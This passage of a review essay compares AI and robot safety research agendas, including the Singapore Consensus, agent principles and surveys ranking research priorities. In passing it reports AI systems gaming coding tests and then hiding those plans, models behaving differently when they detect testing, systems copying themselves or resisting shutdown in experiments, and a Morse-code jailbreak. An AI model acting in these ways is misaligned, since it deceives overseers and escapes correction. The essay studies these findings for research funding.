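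| A second-hand market for robots | Insurers, regulators, businesses, roboticists | Medium term |
| Teaching users to live with robots | Researchers in human–robot interaction, education and psychology | Medium term |
| Agreed datasets for training robots | Engineers | Medium term |
| Resolving conflicts between goals and values | Policy experts, regulators | Long term |

The last item is hard because goals such as safety and privacy can conflict. A factory robot can avoid workers more reliably if it tracks them, but the workers may not want their managers to see the tracking data.

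A second table lists eight needs that are less immediate, including cheaper insurance for responsibly produced robots and a possible international coordinating agency. A third lists eight broader questions, such as whether people want children to treat robots as their best friends.

The order is puzzling in places. Evaluating whether robots are safe and effective is in the less immediate group, after a second-hand market for robots. Reselling robots would reduce waste, but Araiza-Illan and colleagues don't explain why it should come first. They also don't give the timescales in years, so it is difficult to check whether the research is on schedule.

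On regulation, the specialists want an independent organisation to verify each prototype before release using seven kinds of check, including watching and listening to the robot as it runs and reviewing its code and risk assessment. Afterwards, they want someone to be accountable for every change to the hardware or software.

### What a project on predictability would do

One short-term priority is to put predictability into practice. Part of this is predicting when a system will fail, and the working group under the roboticist Michael Milford illustrated it with the software that tells a self-driving car where it is. If *f* is the share of the time that the software is wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that it detects, then the car relies on a wrong position for a share

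*u* = *f* × (1 − *d*)

of the time. Software that is right 99% of the time but never detects its errors gives *u* = 1%. Software that is right only 90% of the time but detects 99% of its errors gives *u* = 0.1%, which is ten times better. Araiza-Illan and colleagues complain that the first system is much more likely to earn its inventors a leading publication.

The example leaves out false alarms. If the second system also raised an alarm during 5% of the time when it was right, the car would be under an alarm for 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.05, or about 14%, of the time. A car that pulled over for a seventh of every journey would be of little use. A research project would therefore have to measure both kinds of mistake, and could proceed like this:

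1. Engineers fit a test car with a much more accurate positioning system for reference, and define an error, for example as being more than half a metre out.
2. They run both kinds of software on the same journeys, including at night, in heavy rain and through roadworks, and record how confident each system was.
3. They choose the level of confidence that triggers an alarm using some of the journeys, then measure undetected errors and false alarms on other roads.
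4. They compare what the car could do after an alarm, such as slowing down, using another sensor or asking a person to take over.

The third step needs a lot of driving. To show with 95% confidence that undetected errors occur less than 0.1% of the time, the engineers would need about 3,000 independent tests with no undetected errors. Successive seconds on the same street don't count as independent tests.

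The roadmap assigns this priority to philosophers as well as engineers. That makes sense because someone has to decide how many needless stops to accept to prevent one undetected error, and passengers bear most of the delay while pedestrians face much of the danger.

Predictability also means that people can anticipate what a robot will do. More predictability isn't always better, because passers-by may bully a delivery robot if they know it will always stop for them.

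### Cars, care and household robots

Two recent agendas on self-driving vehicles ask for more technical work. Sixteen people from universities, public bodies and companies drew up the priorities for British industry in TechWorks' *UK CAM Research Agenda 2025* (2026), using the structure of an earlier European agenda. Eleven organisations reviewed the draft. The document describes them as independent, but three of them, Innovate UK and the universities of Warwick and Coventry, also supplied contributors.

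The contributors want AI that regulators can understand well enough to certify, databases of test scenarios, and research on rural roads with animals and poor mobile coverage. They report that no standard method yet exists to verify and validate autonomous vehicles. They insist that Britain must concentrate its limited money, but decline to rank their priorities because these "vary depending on specialisms and funder priorities".

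On behalf of two computing research bodies, five authors answered a request for information from the US Department of Transportation. Griffin (2025) summarises their response in *Accelerating Safe Automated Vehicle Deployment*. They mainly propose a national store of rare but dangerous failures, so that every company can learn from one company's accident. They also want research on driving in snow and ice, records that let investigators reconstruct a crash, and AI that works without a reliable internet connection. The British group also worried about poorly connected rural roads, which suggests a real gap in research.

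The Institute for Driverless Transport, a new British body, held roundtables that asked about the people driverless vehicles might put out of work, a concern neither of the other groups started from. According to Highways News' *Institute for Driverless Transport launches the IfDT Research Roadmap*, the institute's first questions include what a fair transition would look like for over a million exposed workers, and whether disabled passengers would be safe in shared vehicles without staff.

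In *Responsible and adaptive robots in care home settings* (2025), Boudouraki, Waheed and colleagues showed robots and wearable sensors to four older adults and four professionals with experience of care homes. The groups sat at separate tables so that neither would dominate. The professionals opposed using robots to feed residents, because carers use mealtimes to talk to residents and notice how they are. They preferred robots to work "backstage", for example by carrying bedsheets. They also feared that managers would use sensor data on staff to cut costs. Eight people can't represent the care sector, but their objections suggest specific research questions, such as whether a robot that fetches laundry saves staff more time than they spend cleaning and supervising it.

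The Institution of Mechanical Engineers' 2025 report on home care robots mainly recommends regulation. Loughborough University's *Clearer rules needed to keep home care robots safe, ethical and effective* lists the report's nine recommendations, which include a dedicated regulator and safety standards for homes, where children, pets and untrained users are present. Only one of the nine is chiefly about funding research and innovation.

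In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. This is a position paper by five researchers, so it shows what they think but not how many other specialists agree. They explain that engineers have traditionally defined safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of dangerous physical states, such as collisions. Mathematical methods can give strong assurances that a robot will avoid these states. But nobody can list every state that is dangerous because of what the objects are, such as a blanket on a heater or an uncut blueberry in a one-year-old's hand. Engineers therefore can't write down the full safety requirement, which is an example of what the 2015 agenda calls the problem of validity.

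Sinha and colleagues ask for research at every stage of a robot's development and use. Training data should include failures as well as successes, although collecting them may put people in danger. Robots should recognise unfamiliar situations, but "unfamiliar" is hard to define for a model trained on much of the internet. Software that blocks unsafe actions must handle as wide a range of tasks as the robot does. Robots also need better sensors, because a robot that can't smell may serve spoiled milk. Researchers need simulations accurate enough to support claims about safety, because testing dangerous behaviour in real homes is unsafe.

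### Which needs are specific to robots?

If the same software ran on an ordinary computer, research would no longer need to address limits on force, soft materials, driving in snow, safe ways to stop, or repair and disposal. It would still need to address explanations, liability shared among several companies, deliberate misuse and lost jobs.

Some needs apply to all AI systems but are harder to meet for robots. Privacy is one, because a robot can take a camera into private spaces such as bathrooms. Both the Dagstuhl group and Sinha and colleagues cite a robot vacuum cleaner that recorded someone on the toilet. Testing is also slower for robots than for chatbots, on which a developer can try thousands of dangerous requests overnight without anyone getting hurt.

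By this test, few of Dagstuhl's 12 urgent priorities are specific to robots. Indicators of progress, better teaching and agreed training data make as much sense for AI in general. The second-hand market is the clearest exception. The participants argued convincingly that robots are different, but most of the differences they raised when discussing safety, sustainability and accountability are missing from the list of priorities.

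The Singapore Consensus, the largest AI safety agenda, leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars, so robotics panels have to bring research on driving in snow or on safe physical contact to funders' attention. A household robot run by a general-purpose model falls partly under both AI safety and robotics agendas. AI safety researchers may check whether the model makes dangerous plans, but they are less likely to check how hard the robot's hand grips a person's arm.

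## What research do international AI safety meetings ask for?

Researchers, company employees and officials met in Singapore in April 2025 and again in May 2026 to agree on what AI safety research should address. Each meeting produced an edition of the Singapore Consensus, an agenda of technical research on general-purpose AI. By 2026 the contributors included employees of rival American and Chinese companies, so the agenda gives some idea of what competitors are willing to support in public.

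### How the organisers write the agenda

Song, Xue and colleagues' *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) draws on the International AI Safety Report and 13 other sources. Some came from companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and others from academics and government bodies. Participants commented on drafts of this edition and of the update by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), but neither text explains how the organisers chose between conflicting comments.

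| | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| Countries | 11 | 13 |
| Committee | 8 members | 14 members, including the original 8 |
| Companies with employees among the contributors | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others | The same five, plus Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and others |
| Government bodies with staff among the contributors | British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes, EU AI Office, Singaporean agencies and others | The same, plus an Indian ministry and others |
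| Main research areas | 3 | 4 |

The conference's website, SCAI (2025), lists 111 participants for the first meeting. Those from China worked mainly at universities and research institutes, such as Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Chinese technology companies were much more visible in 2026. Four of the 14 committee members that year worked at Chinese universities or laboratories.

The 2025 contributors took part as individuals, so their names on the list don't commit their companies or governments to anything. The list includes an OpenAI researcher and an official from New York City, but nobody from a US federal agency.

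### Three areas of research

The 2025 edition has three main areas. Risk assessment covers how likely and how severe the possible harms are. Development covers building systems that behave as intended, and uses the 2015 agenda's distinction between verification and validation. Control covers monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

For risk assessment, Song and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which test whether AI makes attackers more dangerous by comparing people who have access to an AI system with people who don't. Suppose researchers ask 100 volunteers to break into a practice computer network. Of the 50 without the system, 10 succeed (20%), and of the 50 with it, 15 succeed (30%). The uplift is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27 points, so the system may not have helped at all.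 For an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 10 points, the researchers would need about 290 people in each group. The developer may release a more capable model before they finish testing that many people.

Testers also never find every flaw. Song and colleagues mention a system that gave bomb-making instructions to users who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody discovered until after the system's release. Outside testers might find more, but developers fear that the testers will copy the model, and testers fear that developers will train the model on the test questions. Song and colleagues want a double-blind arrangement in which the testers can't read the model's parameters and the developer can't see which tests they run. Engineers know that secure testing of this kind is possible, but they still have to work out how much access each test requires and how to provide it efficiently.

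The hardest problem in development is often writing down what the system should do. A chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of may learn to flatter them. Song and colleagues describe an AI programming system that found ways to pass automatic tests without solving the problems, and wrote "let's hack" while doing so. Its developer then trained it not to make such plans, and it learned to hide them instead. This is worse than the original fault because people can no longer find the plans by reading the system's reasoning.

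Control research includes watching for misuse. A company has to notice when someone splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spreads them over several accounts. It also has to avoid blocking researchers who test the system for weaknesses, since they may type the same things as an attacker.

A more difficult question is how people can supervise a system that is more capable than they are. Most of the proposals use other AI systems, such as having weaker but more trusted systems check a stronger one. Song and colleagues acknowledge that some of these methods may fail with systems far beyond human ability. They also cite a principle from cybernetics, the study of control, that a controller must generally be at least as complex as the thing it controls. People think slowly and their attention lapses, so there may be systems that nobody can supervise properly.

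### Why several layers of defence?

The Singapore Consensus takes a "defence-in-depth" approach, which means using several protections in case one fails. This is sensible because every method in it has known weaknesses. Testers miss dangerous behaviour, users find ways round a model's training, and monitors fail to detect some attacks.

Suppose a company has three protections and each stops 90% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

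0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%.

But the protections may share a weakness. If 5% of the requests use a trick that defeats all three, at least 5% will get through, 50 times the 0.1% expected if the protections failed independently. Each protection would still stop 90% when tested alone, so a company that tested them only separately would greatly overestimate its safety.

Song and colleagues therefore recommend research on the probability that several control methods succeed together. This seems to be one of the most useful items on the agenda, because adding a fourth protection would achieve very little if it had the same weakness as the other three.

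### Loss of control as a research priority

Song and colleagues define loss of control as advanced AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This could happen if people gradually hand over decisions to AI, or if a system works against their attempts to direct it.

Song and colleagues report that experts disagree about the danger. They quote the International AI Safety Report, according to which some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Song and colleagues conclude that researchers need better ways of assessing the risk. Their argument, like Horvitz's in 2014, is a good reason to do some research, but it doesn't establish how much a funder should spend, because someone who considers the danger implausible will want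 to spend less than someone who expects it.

Researchers separately assess whether a system has the abilities it would need to escape control and how often it tries to use them. For example, they can test whether an AI agent is able to copy itself to another computer, and then whether it does so without being asked. By July 2026, Bengio and colleagues could cite experiments in which systems copied themselves or resisted being shut down. They described the results as early evidence about particular abilities, and judged that the systems of the time were still not capable enough for people to lose control of them.

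Bengio and colleagues also warn that people may deliberately release agents that run on their own, a risk that doesn't depend on machines rebelling. Some agents had already earned cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation, and they report "credible fears" that such systems could soon spread through the internet like an invasive species. Bengio and colleagues recommend preparing security measures in advance.

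Both editions suggest avoiding part of the problem by designing AI that lacks at least one of autonomy, generality and high intelligence, because AI is hardest to control when it combines all three. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in a narrow field but has no autonomy. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. However, companies want the combination. Song and colleagues note that developing more powerful agents is a core aim of AI developers.

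Research on corrigible systems, which don't resist being corrected or switched off, has become less prominent. The 2015 agenda called for it and the 2025 Consensus had an entry on it, but the 2026 main report has none, and Bengio and colleagues don't explain why. In their companion report on agents, they do call for off switches that an agent can't disable. These are useful, but a system that can't reach its off switch may still have a reason to avoid being switched off, which is a different problem.

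### What changed in 2026

The largest change was the addition of **societal resilience** as a fourth main area. In 2025 it was a single paragraph at the end of the section on control. Bengio and colleagues explain that growing numbers of incidents showed preventing harm was not enough, so society also has to prepare for and recover from failures.

This differs from prevention. For example, a developer can train its model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but an attacker may use another model. Bengio and colleagues report that new models had raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. They therefore want research on repairing software faster, especially in essential services. They also recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, teaching the public to recognise scams, and building systems for reporting incidents. Much of this work would suit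 security engineers or biologists better than AI researchers.

Resilience is difficult to study because people learn it through practice, and practising on a real catastrophe would do too much harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating present harms as practice for worse ones. This will work for cyberattacks, which happen constantly, but may teach governments less about a biological attack.

**Misuse** also became a bigger concern. Several developers had reported that their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of their models helping to make biological weapons. Sexual deepfakes had also spread quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which 1.2 million children across 11 countries reported that someone had turned images of them into sexual deepfakes within the past year. They think the science for protecting children is fairly mature and the main obstacles are agreeing on standards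 and getting companies to use them. New research on protecting children may therefore be a lower priority than applying what researchers already know.

The third change concerned **open-weight models**, whose parameters anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these were 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests and ban users, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can remove the filters and retrain it. The developer can't recall the model, because copies spread. Open-weight models also have advantages, since outside researchers can study them freely and they reduce the power of a few companies.

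Researchers are looking for safeguards that survive retraining. One approach is to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. In 2025, Song and colleagues reported that users could often undo existing protections with only dozens of steps of further training. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that undoing the best unlearning methods took several hundred steps, which is still a low barrier. Filtering the original training data looks more promising. Bengio and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models protected after their initial training. Nobody yet knows which other kinds of knowledge this works for.

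Finally, **systems that resist oversight** had become a practical problem for testers. Some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently. When the testing company Apollo Research examined one of Anthropic's Claude models, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo concluded its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence of how well the model was aligned. Developers had also started using AI to run safety tests and supervise other AI, so their own staff might not understand how the supervision worked. Bengio and colleagues ask for tests that models can't distinguish from real use, and for ways to check the AI used for testing and supervision.

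*International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026), by IMDA, the Singaporean agency behind the meeting, gives similar reasons for updating the agenda, including growing misuse and the expected spread of agents. Bengio and colleagues say little about why they removed material. The 2025 edition's section on metrology, the science of measurement, described AI risk assessments as lacking precision and repeatability. The newer edition omits that section, although it gives no sign that anyone has solved the problem.

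### Ten principles for AI agents

The 2026 meeting also produced a companion report on agents. Its contributors argue that agents can do more harm than chatbots because they act directly on other systems, which gives people fewer chances to intervene. They add that doubts about whether agents are reliable and secure were discouraging organisations from using them.

| Stage | Principle | What it requires |
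|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | An agent has only the access its current task needs |
| | Traceable identity | People can tell which agent acted and who authorised it |
| | Auditability | A secure log records what the agent did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Developers test the agent and release it in phases |
| | Adversarial resilience | The agent withstands attacks, including through its tools |
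| | Multi-agent stability | One agent's error doesn't spread through a group |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Checks continue while the agent is running |
| | Interruptibility | People can stop the agent and, where possible, reverse its actions |
| | Legibility | People can follow how the agent reached a decision |
| | Human oversight | A person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions |

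Under the principle of least privilege, an agent that books business trips should have access to the traveller's calendar but not the company's payroll, and it should lose access to the calendar after finishing the booking. The companion report cites Anthropic's advice to restrict both the files an agent can change and the websites it can contact. If a company restricts only the files, a fraudster who takes over the agent may still be able to send confidential data to an outside website.

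The developer can't enforce this alone. Many people installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, directly on their computers, where it ran with all the user's permissions. Anyone who took control of the agent could take control of the computer. The companion report therefore divides the duties among developers, cloud companies and the organisations that use agents.

The ten principles are mostly about good practice, but they also show where research is lacking. The contributors found that tools already existed for some principles, but work on groups of interacting agents was much less mature. When several governments or companies adopt the same principle, the contributors treat this as a sign of convergence. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because governments and companies read one another's guidance, and few would object to a principle such as auditability.

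### Research that competitors could share

Both editions identify "areas of mutual interest", safety research and information that even competitors could share. The usual comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but cooperate on safety. Examples include thresholds for unacceptable risk, reports of serious incidents, and hardware that lets one country check whether another is keeping an agreement without seeing its commercial secrets.

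The definition changed slightly between editions. In 2025 an area qualified if developers would find it in their own interest to share the research widely, and in 2026 if they had little to lose by collaborating. The second test is much easier to pass, since a company may lose almost nothing by sharing its research and still choose not to.

Bengio and colleagues argue that developers could easily share software that removes child abuse images or instructions for making biological weapons from training data, and that no developer benefits from having this material. The argument is convincing for child abuse images but weaker for biology because, as they point out elsewhere, some laboratory methods are useful for both medicine and weapons.

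Suppose a collection of one million biology documents includes 1,000 dangerous ones. A filter catches 95% of these but also removes 1% of the harmless documents. It then removes

- 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 dangerous documents, and
- 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990 harmless ones.

A developer that uses the filter loses more than ten harmless documents for every dangerous one, and its model may perform worse on biology than a competitor's. The filter can be shared at very little cost, but the public benefits only if developers accept this possible disadvantage and use it. The benefit is also limited if one company releases an unfiltered open-weight model that anyone can download. A funder could still support this research, and reducing the 1% error rate would probably be the most valuable part.

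Sharing can be risky too, because someone could use the filter to find dangerous documents. Song and colleagues say that methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could also be too sensitive to share.

Incident reports would presumably be easier to share, but few countries have systems for sharing them. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries for the World Internet Conference and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Even if reporting costs the industry as a whole little, a company that reports an accident may face lawsuits and lose customers to a competitor that stays silent.

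### What "consensus" means without a vote

The organisers wanted the 2025 meeting to show that experts agreed. The document was meant to "demonstrate substantial consensus", according to the conference's web page, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Two months earlier, some countries had refused to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Max Tegmark, a member of the planning committee, told Euronews (2025) that Paris had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety", and praised Singapore for showing otherwise.

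Measuring the participants' agreement, rather than just demonstrating it, would have required a vote or a record of objections. Song and colleagues list the Delphi method among the techniques that AI risk assessors should use more often, so it is odd that they didn't use it on their own agenda. They could at least have asked the participants to rate each item anonymously.

The title also overstates how far the participants agreed. IMDA describes the 2025 agenda as setting out the problems "considered to be of highest priority". Bengio and colleagues found a high level of agreement overall, but they acknowledge in their conclusion that "not all contributors agree on how to best *prioritize*" the research. The safest reading is that the Consensus lists work the participants were willing to call worthwhile.

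Some disagreement does remain in the 2026 text as caveats. For most topics, Bengio and colleagues added short notes on advantages and challenges. They write that it is unclear how much practical value researchers get from studying a model's internal workings. They also warn that better methods for supervising powerful AI could encourage companies to build systems that people can't reliably monitor. These are serious doubts, and it would help to know how many contributors shared them.

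There is still a reasonable case for working without votes. The organisers wanted to start conversations between scientists and governments and to encourage cooperation across borders, and a text that everyone can accept helps with both. Employees of competing companies may also comment more freely if they don't have to vote against one another. A vote would have measured only the opinions of the people invited. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026), Singapore's minister for digital development, hoped the agenda would lead "from dialogue to action" and mentioned offers to fund the projects it prioritised.

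These arguments are reasons for the organisers to publish an agreed text, but they aren't reasons against publishing anonymous ratings too. A funder choosing between projects needs the ratings more than the agreed text.

Some published criticism comes from participants. Bengio and colleagues note that they wrote the agenda in English, that the contributors came from only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people don't use generative AI. Teo made a related complaint that few countries shape the most advanced AI, although it will affect many. She responded partly by involving the UN Development Programme, which was helping to connect the Singapore discussions with a UN dialogue on governing AI. That may give more governments a say, but it doesn't add researchers from the countries that weren't represented to the committee.

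Qiao and colleagues order their concerns differently, and consider misuse and crime, false information, and failures of critical systems the most pressing risks. They also write that people still don't understand well enough what could trigger a catastrophe. Two of the project's three leaders, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, had contributed to the 2025 Consensus, so people can evidently support the same list of research and still differ on which problem is most urgent. Qiao and colleagues are closer to the Consensus in their practical advice, since they too want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release and to keep ways of shutting a system down.

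### Gaps in the evidence

The International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in February 2026, reviews the scientific evidence that the Consensus turns into research priorities. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may adopt measures that prove useless if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. Research can ease this dilemma by providing evidence sooner.

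Bengio and colleagues cite the report as evidence of several gaps. Developers often discover a system's abilities and faults only after releasing it. Some models detect when they are being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. Risk assessors also make little use of the structured methods that engineers apply to aircraft and nuclear power, such as working out which sequences of failures could cause an accident.

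The United Nations now also has a scientific panel on AI. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), the panel's first report informed a meeting in Geneva to which the UN invited all 193 member states. Only 13 countries were represented in Singapore.

The safety report and the Consensus share contributors, so a gap identified in both counts as roughly one judgement. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and sits on the Singapore committee, and Sören Mindermann, a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus, has also worked on the report.

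## Which research do specialists rate as best value?

The Singapore Consensus lists many worthwhile lines of research, but a funder with $10 million can't pay for all of them. The list is unranked, so it gives no reason to choose a better filter for biology data over a better system for reporting incidents. To choose, a funder needs to estimate how much success in each line of research would matter and how much progress the money would buy. Suppose $10 million would reduce a very large danger by 1%, or a danger one-fifth as large by 20%. Ranking by importance alone would favor the larger danger, but the money would do four times as much good if spent on the smaller one.

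### Forecasting AI progress, 2020

In the Delphi study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 12 experts scored each of the panel's proposed research questions and methods from 1 to 5 for importance and for feasibility.

The panel thought the most important question was how to check whether forecasts of AI progress are any good (4.62 for importance, 3.84 for feasibility). Using forecasts to inform decision-makers was almost as important (4.54) but less feasible (3.34). The experts also wanted to know how well anyone can forecast AI over the long term (4.10). Such forecasts take years to check, and the panel rated this question the least feasible (2.13).

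Gruetzemacher and colleagues published the two scores side by side without combining them. They warned that a low score doesn't make a question unimportant, since each question on the list had already been named a priority by at least one expert. Many participants left items blank. Only eight of the 12 rated the importance of checking forecasts, and the organisers couldn't tell why the others hadn't.

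### The 2025 survey

O'Brien and colleagues tried to do the same for all technical research on AI reliability and security. They divided it into 105 areas in 20 categories, leaving out governance and social research. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written publications chosen as examples of these areas. Of those invited, 53 (about 10%) responded between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025. Roughly half of those who gave details about themselves worked at universities, and most of the rest worked for companies or non-profits.

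Respondents chose one or more categories that matched their expertise, then rated the areas within them. They scored from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements about each area: that solving its problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (importance), and that an additional $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress (tractability).

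O'Brien and colleagues then averaged the ratings and multiplied the two averages:

promise = importance × tractability.

An area's promise is its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating, and the highest possible score is 25. For example, nine people rated the oversight and monitoring of AI agents. Their importance ratings add up to 42 and their tractability ratings to 38, so the area's promise is 42/9 × 38/9 = 19.70.

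The respondents made 546 assessments, only about five per area. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question and ranked the other 76.

### Testing and monitoring ahead of theory

The table gives the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues call most promising, with the number of ratings in brackets.

| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
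|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests of whether models deceive, scheme, manipulate people or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
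| 5 | Tests of cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 6 | Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| 7 | Measures and tests for groups of agents | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of groups of agents | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
| 9 | Estimating cyber threats from advanced AI | 4.25 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 18.06 |
| 10 | Managing conflicts between values | 4.50 (4) | 4.00 (4) | 18.00 |
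| 11 | Safety and new behaviour when agents interact | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| 12 | How language models reason, and their limits | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.50 |
| 13 | Checking and applying methods for interpreting models | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 14 | Methods and metrics for evaluation | 4.14 (14) | 4.20 (15) | 17.40 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |

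O'Brien and colleagues count nine of the 15 as evaluation, detection or monitoring. Research in deep learning theory on how training algorithms search for a good model scored lowest, at 4.67 (2.00 × 2.33). Formal verification, which Russell and colleagues had emphasised in 2015, came 54th with 11.80.

The survey's definitions partly explain why evaluation research rates well. A team can build and publish a new test within two years, but a theory may take ten and then turn out to be wrong. Evaluation also rates higher on importance because respondents must assume that someone implements the solutions. A test may reveal that a model can help people make a biological weapon, but this prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result.

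The best evidence that evaluation research is good value comes from the area ranked sixth, hidden or unmeasured abilities. It received 16 ratings on each question, the most of any area, and the respondents agreed closely. The other areas in the science of evaluation category had 14 to 16 ratings each and also finished in the top 25, so the case for evaluation rests on more than the areas that only three or four people rated.

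The evidence on groups of agents is weaker. All six areas in that category finished in the top 18, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a sign of growing concern, but none had more than seven ratings on either question. Respondents chose a category and then went through its areas, so much the same seven people probably rated all six, and a few enthusiasts could have raised the whole category's ranking.

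O'Brien and colleagues advise funders with less than $10 million to support tests of dangerous abilities, work on groups of agents, and "scalable oversight tools". The last recommendation doesn't follow from the ratings, since the five areas in the survey's scalable oversight category rank between 32nd and 69th.

### Important, but hard to advance with $10 million

Respondents thought some problems very important but doubted that $10 million would do much about them. The gap was largest for controlling who and what can access a model (4.75 for importance, 2.75 for tractability). Next came supply-chain security, which means ensuring that nobody has tampered with the hardware and software that go into an AI system (4.57 and 3.00). Protecting a model's parameters from theft (4.50 and 3.25) and preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere (4.00 and 2.75) had similar results.

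O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these problems probably need larger programmes lasting several years, and that governments are well placed to pay for them. This is plausible, but a respondent might have given a low rating either because $10 million was too little or because money wasn't the main obstacle. For example, a company may already know how to restrict access to its model but not want to slow down its own engineers, and a larger research grant wouldn't change that. O'Brien and colleagues could have separated these two explanations by also asking what $100 million would achieve.

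### What one more rating would do

Three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it a 5. If a fourth had answered "neutral", which counts as 3, the average would have been (5 + 5 + 5 + 3)/4 = 4.50. The area's promise score would then have fallen from 5 × 4.25 = 21.25 to 4.50 × 4.25 = 19.13, moving it from first place to a tie for fourth with tests of cyber abilities.

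More ratings make the score steadier. The same extra importance rating of 3 would lower the score for hidden abilities by only 0.34, from 18.59 to 18.25. But the neighbouring scores are so close that the area would still drop from sixth to eighth. A funder can reasonably distinguish the top of this list from the bottom, but not third place from ninth.

The limit of 15 areas is arbitrary too. O'Brien and colleagues write that they kept only areas averaging at least 4 on both questions, but the published list is the 15 areas with the highest product of the two scores. The areas ranked 11th and 12th are included despite tractability scores of 3.86 and 3.50. The area on how language models reason appears on both the list of most promising areas and the list of important areas that are hard to advance. The areas ranked 16th and 19th meet both cut-offs but are missing from the 15, although the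 16th, on transparency and communication between agents, has exactly the same scores as the 15th.

Health researchers have studied how many raters such a ranking needs. Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, drew samples of 15 to 90 from 91 people who had scored ideas for health research, and examined how stable the group's opinion was as the sample grew. According to *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Yoshida wanted to answer a common criticism that another group of experts would have produced a very different ranking. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, a later exercise with 42 scorers, cites experience and simulations showing that opinions converge considerably with 40 or more scorers. Every area in the AI survey had fewer than 20 raters.

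O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the sample was smaller than they had hoped and ask readers to treat the survey as "one piece of evidence among many". They suggest paying respondents next time, which might help more than any change to the formula.

### Is multiplying the averages the right rule?

Multiplying the two scores makes sense because a grant's benefit is roughly the harm that solving the problem would prevent, multiplied by the fraction of the solution the grant would achieve. O'Brien and colleagues also wanted to favour areas that score well on both questions, and multiplication penalises a low score on either.

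The ratings measure agreement with a statement, not an amount of harm or a fraction of a solution. Two areas would both get a 5 if respondents strongly agreed that one would significantly reduce the risk of an accident killing 200 people and the other would significantly reduce the risk of a pandemic killing millions. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a critique of a method that ranks possible failures by multiplying scores for severity, probability and detectability, objects more generally that a 4 on such scales is better than a 2 but not necessarily twice as good, so the products have no clear meaning.

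The objection makes little difference to the top of this ranking. If every answer scored one point lower, so that "strongly disagree" counted as 0 instead of 1, the ten leading areas would stay in the same order. The area on how language models reason would fall from 12th to 14th. The leading areas did well on both questions, so most sensible scoring rules would put them near the top. The small number of ratings is a much bigger problem than the choice of scoring rule.

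A single score can obscure differences that matter to a funder. Research on how language models reason and research on checking interpretation methods both score 17.50, but the underlying ratings are 5.00 and 3.50 for reasoning, and 4.38 and 4.00 for interpretation. A funder willing to risk failure for a larger benefit might prefer reasoning, while a cautious one might prefer interpretation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues' side-by-side scores are more useful for making this choice.

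Averages can also hide a split. Research on AI designs whose safety can be verified drew the greatest disagreement in the survey. Its average importance rating from 12 people was 3.92, but the published variance is so high that seven or eight of them must have given it a 5 and three or four a 1 or 2, with hardly anyone in the middle. A funder would learn more from hearing both sides argue than from the average.

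Neither question covers whether the research could do harm. One respondent worried that work on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area, might also help developers build dangerous abilities, which could cancel out the safety benefit.

### Which harms counted, and who judged them

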